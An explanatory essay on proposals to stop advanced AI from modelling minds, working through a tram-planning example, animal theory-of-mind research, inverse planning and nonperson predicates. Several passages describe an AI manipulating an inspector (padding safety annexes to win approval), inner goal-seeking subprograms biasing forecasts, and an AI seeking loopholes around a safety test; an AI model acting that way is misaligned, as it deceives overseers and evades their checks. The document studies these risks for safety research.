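# Where modelling the environment ends and modelling a mind begins

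## What a ban on modelling minds is meant to achieve

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI that has detailed knowledge of the physical world, including materials, machines and chemistry, but does not model minds. They hope that a system with little knowledge of how people think would, among other benefits, be less able to manipulate people. But people are part of the physical world, so predicting a city accurately requires some way of predicting what its people will do. The designers therefore need a definition of mind-modelling that specifies which predictions or internal structures they want to exclude.

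### World models and the people in them

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, including what the system's own actions will cause. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a model that predicts how the aspects of the environment that matter to the task may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its outputs. It can form without anyone intending it. Zhu suggests that language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, may acquire implicit representations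 of the world because the text describes so many events, actions and consequences.

Every world model leaves something out. A model of the atmosphere, in Zhu's example, captures what matters for the weather and ignores the rest. This makes the proposal conceivable, because perhaps a designer can also choose to leave out minds.

A capable system can leave only so much out of what it models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers built one in. They offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices carry information about the probabilities involved. Enough of these choices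 make it possible to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]. Here n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequences the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, an agent that matches the best possible one on sequences of 51 sub-goals must have the probability right to within 0.1.

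One of their illustrations already involves a person. A maintenance robot can repair a faulty machine itself or go and alert an engineer. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repair fails against the chance of finding an engineer, which depends on a fact about people, namely where engineers tend to be.

The theorem allows for some ignorance. An agent that sometimes fails, or that plans over a limited horizon, can miss rare events, and one that considers only the next step need not reveal a world model at all. The original proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of theirs. So a competent planner of tram lines may know nothing about one eccentric passenger, but it can hardly avoid knowing something about passengers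 in general.

*AI and World Models* (2026) observes that descriptions of world models tend to stress physics, although an AI's actions also have consequences in the human and social world. Trams, for example, obey the laws of motion, but they run on timetables that people wrote for passengers who choose when to travel. Transport researchers can represent these passengers with very little psychology. *A Hyperbolic Transport Model for Passenger Flow on Tram Networks* (2026) describes them with an arrival rate (roughly 1.8 a minute at one point in its example), a queue that grows until a tram comes, and a fraction of those on board who get off at each stop. It spreads arrivals evenly between departures. *A Comprehensive Stochastic Programming Model for Transfer Synchronization in Transit Networks* (2024), which deals with buses, assumes that more passengers arrive close to the timetabled departure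 time, as one would expect of people who have looked it up. Whoever writes a ban on modelling minds has to decide whether to allow a model that includes this pattern.

### The behaviourist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, called the restricted system a "behaviourist genie". The term "genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Task-directed AGI*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people, unlike a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A behaviourist genie would understand the material world very well, perhaps well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology, but would model human minds in very limited ways or not at all.

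A ban on modelling minds might be a rare restriction that makes an AI safer without making it useless. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* sketches two ways to build an AI with this restriction, though neither kind of system exists. A self-modifying system could detect when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds, and then use only a special set of allowed models. Or the designers could start with a system that does not improve itself, whose algorithms they know, and shape its abilities so that it never models people well. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, classed the idea among restrictions that keep an AI from modelling some part of reality, or from modelling it well, and wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such a restriction last when most facts are linked to many others.

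The wording of the proposal changed over several drafts. The earliest called the system a "Butlerian genie" or "AI Butler", after the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. It described an AI kept from modelling human minds, or possibly its own, "overly well". Later drafts changed "overly well" to "beyond some point" and then renamed the system "mindblind". The next name was "behaviorist", for an AI that would not model minds in more detail than some "allowed cap". The current text replaces the cap with a "whitelisted class of models".

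One can only infer the reasons for the name changes from the edits, but most are fairly clear. The first name was misleading because the commandment in *Dune* is about what a machine is like, while the proposal is about what a machine thinks about. "Mindblind" goes too far because it suggests a system with no model of people, and every draft allowed some modelling of them. "Behaviourist" fits better because the system still models people, but not their inner mental lives. Arbital compares the genie to a follower of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, from the days when scientists lost prestige by talking about the inner details of mental life.

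The limit itself was harder to define. "Overly well" is too vague for an engineer to implement, and "beyond some point" implies a threshold without specifying what to measure. A cap on detail specifies a measure, but it may be the wrong one. A detailed model of how crowds move through tram doors is probably harmless, while a single fact about what makes a particular official sign things may not be. A list of permitted models avoids the need for a measure, but someone has to decide what goes on it.

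These edits changed the substance of the ban. The first wording limits a model's accuracy, the cap limits its detail, and the whitelist limits what kind of model it can be. Yudkowsky did not settle on the whitelist. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he mentions that he is writing a list of principles for a limited AI as part of a work of fiction. That list, reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, forbids modelling other minds "in predictively-accurate detail", which combines the limits on accuracy and detail.

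### Five purposes

Part of the trouble with the wording is that the ban has several jobs to do. Arbital names five.

One aim is to avoid creating people inside predictions. "Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for moral harm that happens within an AI's own computations. If the best way to predict a person is to run a model detailed enough to think and feel, then making the prediction creates someone, and ending the computation may kill them. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the number of people created this way could be very large, because some existing algorithms run many simulated versions of a system side by side and nothing limits an AI to one model per living human. An efficient AI might work with probabilities over many possible people and never compute any single one, but even a rough model of a range of people might contain enough of a person to matter. Yudkowsky raised the worry earlier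 in *Nonperson Predicates*, where he imagined hypotheses that are people and that die when the AI finds them false.

The same harm could arise even if a system isn't predicting anyone. For all anyone knows, the most efficient program for allocating memory on a computer cluster might be a complete agent with a model of itself. Arbital's list has a separate item for avoiding mind crime in internal processes like this.

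The ban should also keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, very powerful minds that might exist elsewhere in the universe. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an AI reasoning that such a mind may be running a great many copies of it. The AI cannot tell whether it is one of the copies, and if there are enough of them, it concludes that it probably is. The distant mind then controls what the AI believes about its surroundings, including who its programmers are and what they want. The attack works only through the AI's own model of the distant mind, so an AI that never forms that model is safe from it. A commenter on the page called it "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine.

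The ban is also meant to prevent the system from manipulating its programmers. A good psychological model of them would help it predict their mistakes and what they will overlook. The last purpose is to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible. Arbital says little about how this would work, but presumably an AI that understands minds poorly, including its own, would find it harder to design a better one.

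Arbital describes these goals as different but partly overlapping, and what the ban should forbid depends on which goal it serves. A simulated passenger who suffers is a moral problem even if the simulation gets every real passenger wrong. A short table of the plans an official has approved contains nobody who could suffer, but it might still help a system get a bad plan approved. A test that certified every computation as free of persons would therefore prevent mind crime but not manipulation. Distant superintelligences call for a ban on modelling the whole topic, which may do little harm to the rest of the world model because there are no visible aliens for it to depend on. Humans are much harder to exclude. Arbital says a behaviourist genie might need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something humans have partly affected, which in a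 city covers nearly everything.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the proposal that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the proposal would make AI much safer. If an otherwise controlled AI becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. This second objection is a strong answer to the fear of manipulation but a weaker one to the fear of mind crime, since a perfectly obedient AI could do that harm while answering an ordinary question.

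### The tram planner

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make a case for the ban that depends less on exotic scenarios. They imagine a general AI system that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its makers test it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this should reassure the makers more if the system has no model of human judgement. A system that knows what people approve of may produce a plan that looks good partly because it was aiming to look good, and the makers are using human approval as their check. The plan's appeal is then weaker evidence of its quality, just as a high score is weaker evidence of understanding when a student has learned from past tests instead of the material. In their terms, modelling humans raises the mutual information (the number of bits that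 knowing one thing tells you about another) between the system's outputs and the makers' audit.

A system without human models can still end up producing designs that fool its makers. If the makers keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the system, they will slowly select for designs that are wrong but look right. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models the people judging it.

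We can compare definitions of mind-modelling using an adapted version of their case. An AI plans a city's tram network. It uses ticket records to predict how many people will be waiting at each stop. One morning, after the operator has moved a stop around the corner, a regular passenger walks to the old one. The AI may or may not have predicted this. When the plan is ready, the AI submits it to one inspector, whose name it knows and whose past decisions are on file.

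The AI gets information about people from the task itself, before it observes any passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people reveal a little about the motives behind them. An abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. An order for a tram network reveals far more, such as that people want to travel and dislike long waits, and the AI needs some of this information to do the job. A workable ban therefore has to block only some information about people. There are five main proposals for what it should block.

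- The AI may not represent what someone believes or wants as distinct from how things are, so it can learn that regulars turn up at yesterday's stop but cannot represent this passenger as thinking that the tram still leaves from there.
- No part of the world model may itself select actions in pursuit of a goal, which excludes a simulated passenger who plans a route and leaves arrival rates alone.
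- The AI may not predict a particular individual much better than general facts about people and the situation allow, so it has to treat the inspector much as it would treat any other inspector.
- The designers list the kinds of model of people that the AI may use, such as formulas for queues, and forbid all others.
- Mind-modelling comes in degrees with no sharp line, and the designers restrict what the AI does with its predictions of people, letting it use them to place stops, say, but not to word the plan so that the inspector will sign.

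## Forbidding the attribution of beliefs and desires

A ban on belief attribution would let the AI represent how things are, but not what anyone else believes or wants. The case for the ban starts from how manipulation usually works. Suppose somebody wants the inspector to sign a bad tram plan. Unless they use bribes or threats, they need to know what she believes and cares about so that they can make signing look sensible to her. If she cares about wheelchair access and wrongly believes that the north line has passed its safety review, they put the ramps on the first page and keep quiet about the review. They can see a reason to keep quiet only if they can represent her belief as different from the facts. Representations of this kind are therefore the dangerous ones, so banning them seems to address the danger directly.

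It would also leave most of the tram planner intact. Arrival rates, queues and the share of riders who get off at each stop don't involve anyone's beliefs. The planner could even keep the tendency of passengers to turn up shortly before a scheduled departure, as a curve that the AI fits to ticket records.

Computer scientists have already described the ability that worries the ban's supporters. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) deals with choosing animated characters' actions by modelling what an observer will infer from them. An AI that could write this way would word the tram plan according to what it expected the inspector to conclude.

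### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Psychologists' term "theory of mind" comes from a paper about a chimpanzee, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined it as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes such states directly and because attributing them helps to predict what others will do. They put off the question of whether the chimpanzee's theory was any good, so their definition depends on what an individual represents, not how accurately. A ban based on it would forbid an AI from attributing wishes to the inspector even if it got them completely wrong, but would allow an AI to predict her every signature from her diary as long as it didn't represent her wishes.

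The chimpanzee, Sarah, watched half-minute videos of a person trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung from the ceiling or lay outside a cage with a heavy box in the way. The trainer paused each video in its last few seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They also considered a rival explanation, that she had met similar problems herself and picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence.

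Another limitation of Sarah's task is that the actor had no mistaken beliefs, so anyone who could see what would solve the problem could choose correctly without considering what the actor thought. The false-belief test separates reasoning about the facts from reasoning about someone's beliefs. In the usual version, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. A child who considers only where the object is will name the new place. The right answer is the old place, and giving it seems to require representing the character's belief separately from the facts. Predicting where a passenger will go when their tram stop has moved overnight without their knowledge poses the same test.

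Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Later results for apes were more favourable. *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, a set of lecture slides, lists a 2017 study in which apes looked in anticipation to where a person with a false belief would go.

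### Inverse planning

Planning runs from what a person believes and wants to what they do. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how an observer reasons in the other direction, which they called inverse planning. As *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* explains it, the observer imagines how someone with a given goal would plan, and treats an action as likelier the better it serves that goal. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal. With beliefs included, the rule is:

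P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every combination of belief and desire, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the old tram stop was east of the passenger's front door and the new one is west of it. Before he sets out, the AI estimates a 0.3 probability that he still believes the stop is to the east. If he believes this, he walks east with probability 0.9. If he knows about the change, he walks east with probability 0.05, perhaps out of habit. The AI then sees him walk east. The products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the probability that he believes the stop is to the east is now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89.

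That calculation assumes that he wants a tram. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that he wants coffee from a kiosk beside the old stop, and that if he does, he walks east with probability 0.9 whatever he believes about trams.

| What he wants | Where he thinks trams leave | Prior | Chance he walks east | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | East | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.67 |
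| Tram | West | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 | 0.09 |
| Coffee | East | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.07 |
| Coffee | West | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.17 |

The probability that he believes "east" is now only 0.74, and the probability that he wants coffee has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) made the general point in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

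A ban therefore can't sensibly cover beliefs but not desires. An AI that may represent the passenger's desires but not his beliefs has to assume that he knows where the trams leave. The products are then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the tram and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for coffee, so the AI assigns a probability of two thirds to his going for coffee, although he is on his way to catch a tram.

The method assumes that people act fairly rationally on their beliefs and goals, as does the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the "intentional stance". People don't always do so, and *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) adds emotions and biases to the model, because an unexpected action may mean that an emotion has changed someone's goal or belief. Researchers working on machines still draw on the Bayesian account. For example, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites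 the work on inferring beliefs and desires together.

### The logical problem

Inverse planning has separate terms for beliefs and desires, so designers could simply forbid those terms. But an AI can often make the same predictions without them.

Suppose the tram planner needs to know whether the passenger will still be standing at the old stop after five minutes. Ignoring the coffee, suppose the probability is 0.8 if he believes the trams leave from there and 0.1 if he doesn't. After seeing him walk east, the AI gives that belief a probability of 0.89 (0.885 before rounding), so the chance that he will still be there is 0.885 × 0.8 + 0.115 × 0.1, or about 0.72. An AI with no variable for belief could store the 0.72 directly. With enough records, it could get the figure by counting how many of the regulars who walk east on the first morning after a move are still at the old stop five minutes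 later.

Animal psychologists call this the "logical problem". Any hypothesis that an animal predicts behaviour by attributing a mental state has a behaviour-reading alternative, on which the animal predicts the behaviour directly from the same cues. Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, gives the example of a child who expects her dog to run after a bone. She may judge that the dog sees the bone, because its eyes are open and nothing blocks its gaze. Or she may know only that dogs with open eyes and a clear line of gaze to a bone tend to run after it. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes the philosopher Robert Lurz's general method for constructing these alternatives, which is to identify the observable facts on which the animal would base its attribution and substitute them for the mental state.

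Povinelli and Vonk (2003) raised the problem in *Chimpanzee minds*, applying it to a well-known series of experiments. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room in which an experimenter hid food. The low-ranking animal went for the food more readily if its rival had not watched. In one version, a dominant animal that had watched (call him Joe) was replaced by one that hadn't (Mary). If the subject was bolder with Mary, the experimenters took this as a sign that it understood who knew what. Povinelli and Vonk replied that the subject needs only a rule about behaviour: Joe will probably go after the food because he was present and facing it, and Mary probably won't because she was absent. A chimpanzee that does attribute knowledge must have this rule too, since it can only tell who knows by noticing who was there.

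False-belief tests can also be passed using a rule that doesn't mention beliefs. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, quotes one such rule from the psychologist Josef Perner. It says that a person who is looking when an object is put in one place, isn't looking when it is moved to another, and has to get it will go to the first place. The same rule covers the passenger if the object is a tram stop.

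Povinelli and Vonk thought that a different kind of experiment could avoid the problem. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time. Since she has never seen how people wearing them behave, they reasoned, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing if she begs only from the person in the blue bucket. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, responds to a version of this test that uses goggles by suggesting that the animal may have learned only that whoever wears the opaque pair can't do things.

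Lurz proposed an experiment with an illusion instead. Chimpanzees learn that orange bananas are fakes and that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. A subject that understands how things look to others should take a real banana from behind the screen, because the banana will look fake to its rival, who will ignore it. Buckner offered an alternative explanation for this design too. The subject could group "yellow thing behind a red screen" with "orange thing in the open" because the same actions seem appropriate to both, and use that group to predict the rival's behaviour.

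Each of these twins requires a good deal of learning and abstraction, which makes some of them less believable as accounts of chimpanzees. That is little reassurance to AI designers, because they would be removing belief variables from a system that may be extremely good at finding abstract patterns in large records of behaviour.

### Does economy give a mindreader away?

Andrew Whiten, a comparative psychologist, holds that mindreading can be recognised by how it simplifies prediction. As Heyes explains his view, a mindreading animal does what psychologists do when they speak of thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving saline injections each make a rat press a lever for water more often, drink more water and tolerate a bitter taste. A psychologist could link every cause to every effect, but it is simpler to link them all through one intervening variable, thirst. "She knows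 the food is there" could play the same part in a chimpanzee's predictions. An intervening variable of this kind is a latent variable, a quantity that is never observed directly but is inferred because it explains what is observed.

Using one variable for the passenger's belief reduces the number of links a model needs. Suppose there are four cues about him: he used the old stop yesterday, he was away when the operator put up notices, he is holding an old map, and he is walking east. There are five things he may do: wait at the old stop, ignore an arrow pointing west, ask a stranger why the tram is late, complain to the operator, and turn round when someone tells him about the move. Linking each cue directly to each response takes 4 × 5 = 20 links, while linking them all through the belief variable takes 4 + 5 = 9. With a thousand cues and a thousand responses, direct linking takes a million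 links and the belief variable reduces that to two thousand.

Fewer links can also mean better predictions. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* explains the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's criterion for estimating how well a model will predict new data. A model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the existing data when its adjustable numbers are set to their best-fitting values, minus the count of those numbers. If every link counts as one adjustable number, the model with 20 links loses 11 more points than the model with fewer links. To match that model's score, it has to make the data about 60,000 times more probable (e to the power 11).

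The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applied such criteria to the models that chimpanzees might use to predict one another. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), she argues that this reveals an adaptive advantage of mindreading. If she is right, an AI that learns from limited data would gain the same advantage by forming a variable for belief. Designers enforcing the ban would then have to keep working against a tendency that their own training rewards.

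Economy is harder to use as a test for whether the variable is there. Whiten suggests trying a new cue and seeing whether it produces all the old responses at once. Heyes objects that direct links can produce the same result. The new cue may resemble an old one, or the animal may have met the two together often enough for one to evoke the other. An AI that treats an out-of-date phone app like an out-of-date map might also be relying on a resemblance or a learned association.

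Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, observes that defenders and critics of mindreading both appeal to simplicity. Defenders say that mindreading unifies many observations, and critics say that it adds a step the observations don't require. Sober proposes looking at two responses together, because data on a single response to a cue can't show what lies between the cue and the response. Two responses should vary together even when the cue stays the same if one internal state drives both, but not if the cue drives each separately. He would combine two existing experiments in which chimpanzees stole food, one with a choice of clear and opaque tunnels, the other with a choice of noisy and silent trapdoors. A chimpanzee that thinks about whether its rival will notice should tend to pass both tests or fail both.

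Engineers could try something similar by training many copies of the tram planner. If the copies that wrongly predict where the passenger will wait also tend to be wrong about whether he ignores the arrow, both predictions probably depend on a shared variable.

But Andrews argues that a behaviour-reader can unify its cues just as well with a concept that isn't about minds, such as detection. Litmus paper detects acid, and nobody thinks it has a mind. A chimpanzee could learn that it gets food when its rivals don't detect it, and this would connect the opaque tunnel with the silent trapdoor. So correlated responses are evidence of a common variable, but they leave open whether it represents a mental state.

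### What the variable is about

The tram planner could have a variable on the border between modelling the environment and modelling a mind. Suppose it records the stop where each passenger last caught a tram, and predicts that people will go back there. It will then predict that the passenger will walk east, as if it had represented his false belief.

Such a record would count as a modest form of mindreading under a theory by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly. As Heyes describes the theory, an agent "registers" an object at the place where it last encountered it, and will then act as if the object is there. Registrations are somewhat like beliefs, since they can be wrong and they guide action. But an agent can't register something that has never existed, whereas people can believe in ghosts. A ban on attributing full-blown beliefs would allow the planner's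 record, which is a column in a ticketing database, but a ban on attributing registrations would forbid it.

Some philosophers think the logical problem applies to far more than mindreading. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, traces it to what the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory's unobservable entities succeed in connecting one observation with another, then a law that connects the observations directly can replace them. This argument works against any unobservable in science, so she thinks it gives no special reason to doubt that apes read minds. She recommends that experimenters look across many experiments instead. Apes treat closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head alike, and the common factor is that the other animal can't see. She also complains that researchers tend to propose behaviour-reading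 hypotheses after the results are in, with a new rule for each finding.

This is a good argument about apes, though *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* raises a fair doubt about it, since an animal might be able to keep track of mental states in a wide variety of circumstances without representing them. Whether or not that doubt is justified, the argument fails as a defence of the ban. Hempel answered the dilemma by saying that scientists need not give up theoretical terms just because they can do without them. Designers who forbid an AI to use belief variables have chosen to give up such terms, and the dilemma shows how the AI will manage without them.

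Buckner sees an even more general problem, about how any representation comes to be about one thing and not another. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. If a horse wore a good cow costume and had the right sound and smell, we would call it a cow. Yet few would conclude that our concept of a cow is only a concept of those cues. Buckner adapts a solution from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which is to look at how the representation changes with learning. The representation is about cows if the learner can notice mistakes and pick up new evidence, and if getting better at telling cows from other things guides how it revises the representation.

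This suggests a test for the tram planner that Povinelli and Vonk's argument doesn't rule out in advance. The operator could start announcing moves by text message. If the AI learns that a passenger whose phone was off is like one who was away when the notices went up, applies this to other predictions, and stops using the cue when it proves misleading, Buckner would have grounds for saying that it represents what passengers believe, whatever the engineers call the variable.

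Buckner's test is the best of these proposals for deciding what a system represents, but it makes the ban much harder to write. The test doesn't require a single well-marked variable, and Buckner says there need not be a clear point at which representation begins. To comply, designers would have to stop the AI from refining its cues to track people's beliefs more closely, even though better cues also give better forecasts of where people will stand.

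### Manipulation without beliefs

An early experiment on chimpanzees shows how little a deceiver may need to represent. Guy Woodruff and David Premack let chimpanzees see food go into one of two containers that they couldn't reach. A trainer in green would share the food if he found it, while a trainer in white would keep it. As Heyes recounts, the animals learned to point the trainer in green to the food and the trainer in white to the empty container. Premack and others later accepted that the animals might have learned only which way of pointing got them food with which clothes, though that would have been enough to send the trainer in white to the wrong container.

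Povinelli and Vonk make the point about deception in general. A deceptive chimpanzee wants another animal to do something, and whichever account is right, it must know how its own behaviour affects what the other does. It may or may not also think about the other's mind.

Suppose the AI now has the inspector's past decisions, which show that she signed nine in ten of the plans whose safety annex ran past forty pages, but only half of the others. The reason may be that she gives up reading long annexes and trusts that all is well. The AI can learn that long annexes bring signatures, and write a long annex, without representing any of this. *Minimal theory of mind*, by Butterfill and Apperly, distinguishes theory of mind *ability*, which exploits or influences facts about what others perceive or believe, from theory of mind *cognition*, which represents those mental states as such. A ban on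 belief attribution forbids the cognition but still allows manipulation, which needs only the ability.

The ban would still make some manipulation harder. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk allowed, in a later paper that Andrews quotes, that reasoning about mental states might help in relatively new situations. An AI has to learn rules about behaviour from past behaviour, but an inspector in her first week has no record, and there is no data on how often a new kind of lie works. An AI that could represent the inspector's beliefs might work out how to deceive her on the first attempt, while one restricted to cues would have to experiment or borrow rules from the records of other officials. If it has thousands of those records, the advantage of representing her beliefs may be small.

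Forbidding these attributions can also make it harder to help people. The representation that helps someone mislead the inspector also helps the operator notice that a passenger is mistaken and tell him where his tram leaves. The restricted AI could learn to send a notice to everyone who used the old stop last week, but it would need some other way to recognise unusual cases, such as a visitor with a ten-year-old guidebook.

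A ban on belief variables therefore does little to prevent manipulation unless designers also limit what the AI can learn from people's responses. They could, for instance, withhold the inspector's file or stop the AI from trying out different versions of a plan on her. Those limits would hinder the AI whether it models people's beliefs or only their behaviour.

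## Forbidding agent-like structure inside the model

An AI with no variable for anyone's beliefs could still simulate whole people, which would be worse. Suppose the tram planner predicts crowds by simulating every resident of the city in enough detail that the simulated residents plan their journeys, grow cold at the stops and resent the delays. Their beliefs would be spread through the simulation, so engineers looking for a belief variable might find none. A ban on agent-like structure, meaning any part of the model that selects actions to pursue a goal, covers this case because it depends on what the model does when it runs, not on what the model is about.

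The best argument for this ban is that two of the dangers don't depend on what is being modelled. If a computation can suffer, its suffering is equally bad whether or not it resembles a real passenger. And if part of a model pursues goals of its own, it can do damage even if nobody meant it to represent a person. Yudkowsky describes a route to mind crime (moral harm inside an AI's computations) that involves no humans. An AI considering how intelligent life develops on other planets might imagine civilisations in such detail that their members can think and feel. Unlike a ban on modelling humans, a ban on agents inside the model would forbid this. *Computation Hazards* treats the whole family of problems as harms that can arise simply from a vast amount of computing.

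### The nonperson predicate

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky proposed testing an AI's hypotheses before the AI uses them. The test is a predicate, a function that returns one of two values. It must return 1 for every person, and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, even a pocket calculator. A 0 therefore means "definitely not a person", while a 1 means only "don't know". Programmers already rely on one-sided tests such as type checkers, which reject some programs that would have worked so that they never pass one containing certain kinds of error.

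Designers can build such a test without a full theory of consciousness, as long as they understand enough to recognise some things that lack it. They can also combine several tests. If no test ever clears a person, then a model is safe to run once any one test clears it. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear the vast majority of models, leaving more specialised tests for models of people.

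A test can be perfectly safe but useless. In *Nonperson predicate*, a later encyclopedia entry, Yudkowsky gives the example of a test that clears only rocks. An AI allowed to model only rocks can't plan trams. According to *mindcrime introduction*, a useful test has to clear some designs for the AI itself, some designs for its internal processes, and models of people that are good enough for the AI's work. The models of people are likely to be the hardest to clear. A queue formula should pass easily, but a model of how passengers behave when a tunnel fills with smoke may need to include fear, confusion and concern for others, and each addition makes it harder to be sure that the model doesn't contain a person. Yudkowsky argued that labelling those parts "abstract" doesn't help, because they still take part in the computation.

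Arbital adds that the test can't clear a whole family of programs at once if the family is Turing-complete, meaning that its programs can carry out any computation. Even a model of bodies moving under gravity might, with an enormous number of bodies, work as a computer that runs a person. Limiting the number of bodies would presumably prevent this. An AI that is looking for ways around the test is harder to deal with. If it can't use the best method of predicting people, it will try the next best, which is unusually likely to be a loophole that encodes a person in a way the designers never imagined.

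Designers can't safely run a model to find out whether it is a person, because running it would create the person. Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment that the predicate must not commit mind crime while it evaluates a program. Handing the problem to a cleverer AI doesn't avoid this. When a reader suggested it, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. So the test has to work from a program's structure, much as an engineer can tell from the drawings that a bridge will stand.

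Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial predicates to offer. Using the ban on agent-like structure as a predicate would clear any model in which nothing selects actions in pursuit of a goal. That is safe only if everything that can suffer is also an agent. A simulated passenger could move according to a fixed script while the simulation still included whatever happens in a brain when someone feels cold. The predicate would clear him because he chooses nothing, but he might still suffer.

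### Unexpected agents

The ban more closely fits the other danger, agent-like parts that arise in a system without anyone planning them. Kumar and Garrabrant call these "unexpected agents" in *Thoughts on Human Models* and expect more of them in systems that model humans, because humans are agent-like. To predict people who reason about consequences, a system may have to search through a large set of possible predictors, some of which will reason about consequences themselves.

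Suppose the tram-planning AI searches for a good model of the city's transport department and finds a program that plans towards a goal. The program predicts officials well because it works somewhat as they do. But nobody chose its goal, and the rest of the AI relies on its forecasts. If one tram plan would serve the program's goal better than another, the program could bias its forecasts so that the AI picks that plan.

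Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system built to predict human preferences is slightly more likely to have this problem. They don't explain the estimate, but it seems reasonable because a powerful search can turn up goal-seeking programs even for tasks that have nothing to do with people, such as memory allocation, Arbital's example. If they are right, the risk of unexpected agents is a weak reason to keep humans out of the world model, but a good reason to check the model for agents.

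### Comparing agents with devices

Engineers can't do that checking without a definition of an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from how well two kinds of explanation predict what a system does. A device explanation is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

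P(agent | moves) = P(agent) × P(moves | agent) / [P(agent) × P(moves | agent) + P(device) × P(moves | device)]

Suppose engineers isolate the part of the tram planner that predicts one passenger's walk through a grid of streets. Before looking at its output, they give a probability of 0.1 that this part is an agent. At each crossing the simulated passenger can go four ways. If the part is an agent that wants to reach the tram stop, it takes the best street with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.05. If it is a device, it picks a street at random, so each has a probability of 0.25. The passenger takes the best street five times in a row. The agent hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.85⁵, or about 0.444, and the device hypothesis gives it 0.25⁵, or about 0.00098. The posterior is

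0.1 × 0.444 / (0.1 × 0.444 + 0.9 × 0.00098) ≈ 0.98

One wrong turn among the five would lower it to about 0.75. Orseau and colleagues use a prior of one half, which would raise the first result to 0.998.

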